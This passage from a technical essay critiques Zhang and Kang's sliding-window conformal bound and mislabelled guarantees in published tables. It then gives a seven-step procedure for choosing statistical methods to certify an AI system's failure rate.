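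Some of these problems may arise only because the short workshop paper left out details for lack of space. But until someone can reproduce the numbers, the experiment is not a reason to prefer conformal methods for bounding a mean failure rate.

### Why the sliding-window bound is only approximate

For agents whose behaviour changes over time, Zhang and Kang propose an online version. At each step, it takes the 95% quantile qₜ of the last 100 losses and smooths it:

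R̂ₜ = 0.8 · R̂ₜ₋₁ + 0.2 · qₜ

For pass/fail losses, qₜ is 0 if at most five of the last 100 outputs failed and 1 otherwise. At the coding agent's failure rate, fewer than 1% of windows would have so few failures. The smoothed bound should therefore stay close to 1, but the reported value was 0.158.

The method makes more sense for graded losses, but it reacts late. Suppose every loss is 0.2 and then jumps to 0.6. The quantile doesn't move until the sixth new loss, because 95% of the window is still at 0.2. Smoothing delays the bound further, so it comes within 0.05 of 0.6 only after the fifteenth. All 15 new losses exceed the bound in force when they arrive. Zhang and Kang report reaction times of 10 to 15 steps, which fits this calculation.

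Adaptive conformal inference would respond to such a run of misses by raising its threshold until the long-run average recovered. The sliding-window method does not track its misses, so it does not correct for them. If losses rose slightly in every round, each new loss would exceed every loss in the window, and therefore the bound, so coverage would be zero for as long as the rise lasted.

Zhang and Kang defend the method by citing a result for streams in which dependence fades with distance (*β-mixing*). Coverage then falls by an amount of order φ(w), where w is the window width and φ(w) measures the dependence that remains between outputs w steps apart. The user can't work out from this how much to subtract from 95%. The next output also comes right after the window, so it may depend strongly on the latest losses however wide the window is. And the argument doesn't cover the drift that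 the method is meant to track, because dependence can fade even while the distribution changes.

The smoothed quantile could still be useful on a dashboard, where someone looks into a sudden rise, but it shouldn't appear in a contract as a 95% bound.

### When the label on a method is wrong

Published comparisons aren't a reliable guide to which guarantee a method gives. Khosravi and Huo's table lists conformal risk control, *Conformal Arbitrage* and Mohri and Hashimoto's claim filter as high-probability methods, but all three have marginal guarantees. Angelopoulos and colleagues contrast their theorem for conformal risk control, which bounds an expectation, with earlier work on high-probability control.

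The table also lists all three as controlling the released risk, which conformal risk control does only in special cases.

Zhang and Kang make a similar mistake when they say that conformal risk control gives a high-confidence guarantee under exchangeability. They also introduce all three of their families with the formula P(R ≤ bound) ≥ 1−δ, although only their concentration bounds satisfy it.

With the 1,000 calibration questions above, a buyer misled in this way would think the true miss rate had at most a 5% chance of exceeding the target, when the chance is actually 48%.

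### A procedure for choosing a method

Computing time need not influence the choice of method. In Zhang and Kang's timings, the slowest method took 0.13 seconds for 1,000 outputs, far less time than it takes to generate them.

1. **Write down the rate that matters to the reader of the certificate.** If users see only released answers, this is the released risk. If they see a set of answers, it is the rate at which sets miss. State the population, the grader and the unit that counts as one trial, such as a whole conversation.

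2. **Check that the target is reachable.** Kotte also recommends doing this before calibrating anything. If the system's risk exceeds α, it must withhold at least the share given by the abstention floor, and usually far more. The sample must contain at least ln(1/δ)/α examples, and several times that number if some are likely to fail.

3. **Decide whether one calibration has to be good by itself.** A contract for one deployed system needs a high-probability guarantee. A marginal guarantee is enough for a provider that recalibrates often and cares only about the average over all its calibrations.

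4. **Pick the method that bounds this rate.** For the failure rate of a frozen system, use Clopper–Pearson on pass/fail losses. For partial credit, use the Chernoff form, or empirical Bernstein if there are thousands of examples with low variance. For a release threshold, use fixed-sequence testing and start where the system should release comfortably more than the minimum sample. For answer sets, use split conformal prediction, with Zwart's correction if step 3 calls for high probability.

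5. **Decide how often to look.** If the sample size is fixed, the methods in step 4 are enough. If anyone may stop early, extend the test or recalibrate as data arrive, use an anytime-valid method from the first example.

6. **Plan for change.** A new model, a new group of users or a new tool calls for fresh examples and a new certificate. Between certificates, an adaptive threshold can hold down the long-run error rate, and a betting alarm on released answers can reveal a breach. Neither extends the old certificate to the changed system.

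7. **Fix α, δ, the method and the stopping rule before grading anything.** If there are enough examples, set some aside for an audit, and don't use them to choose the threshold.
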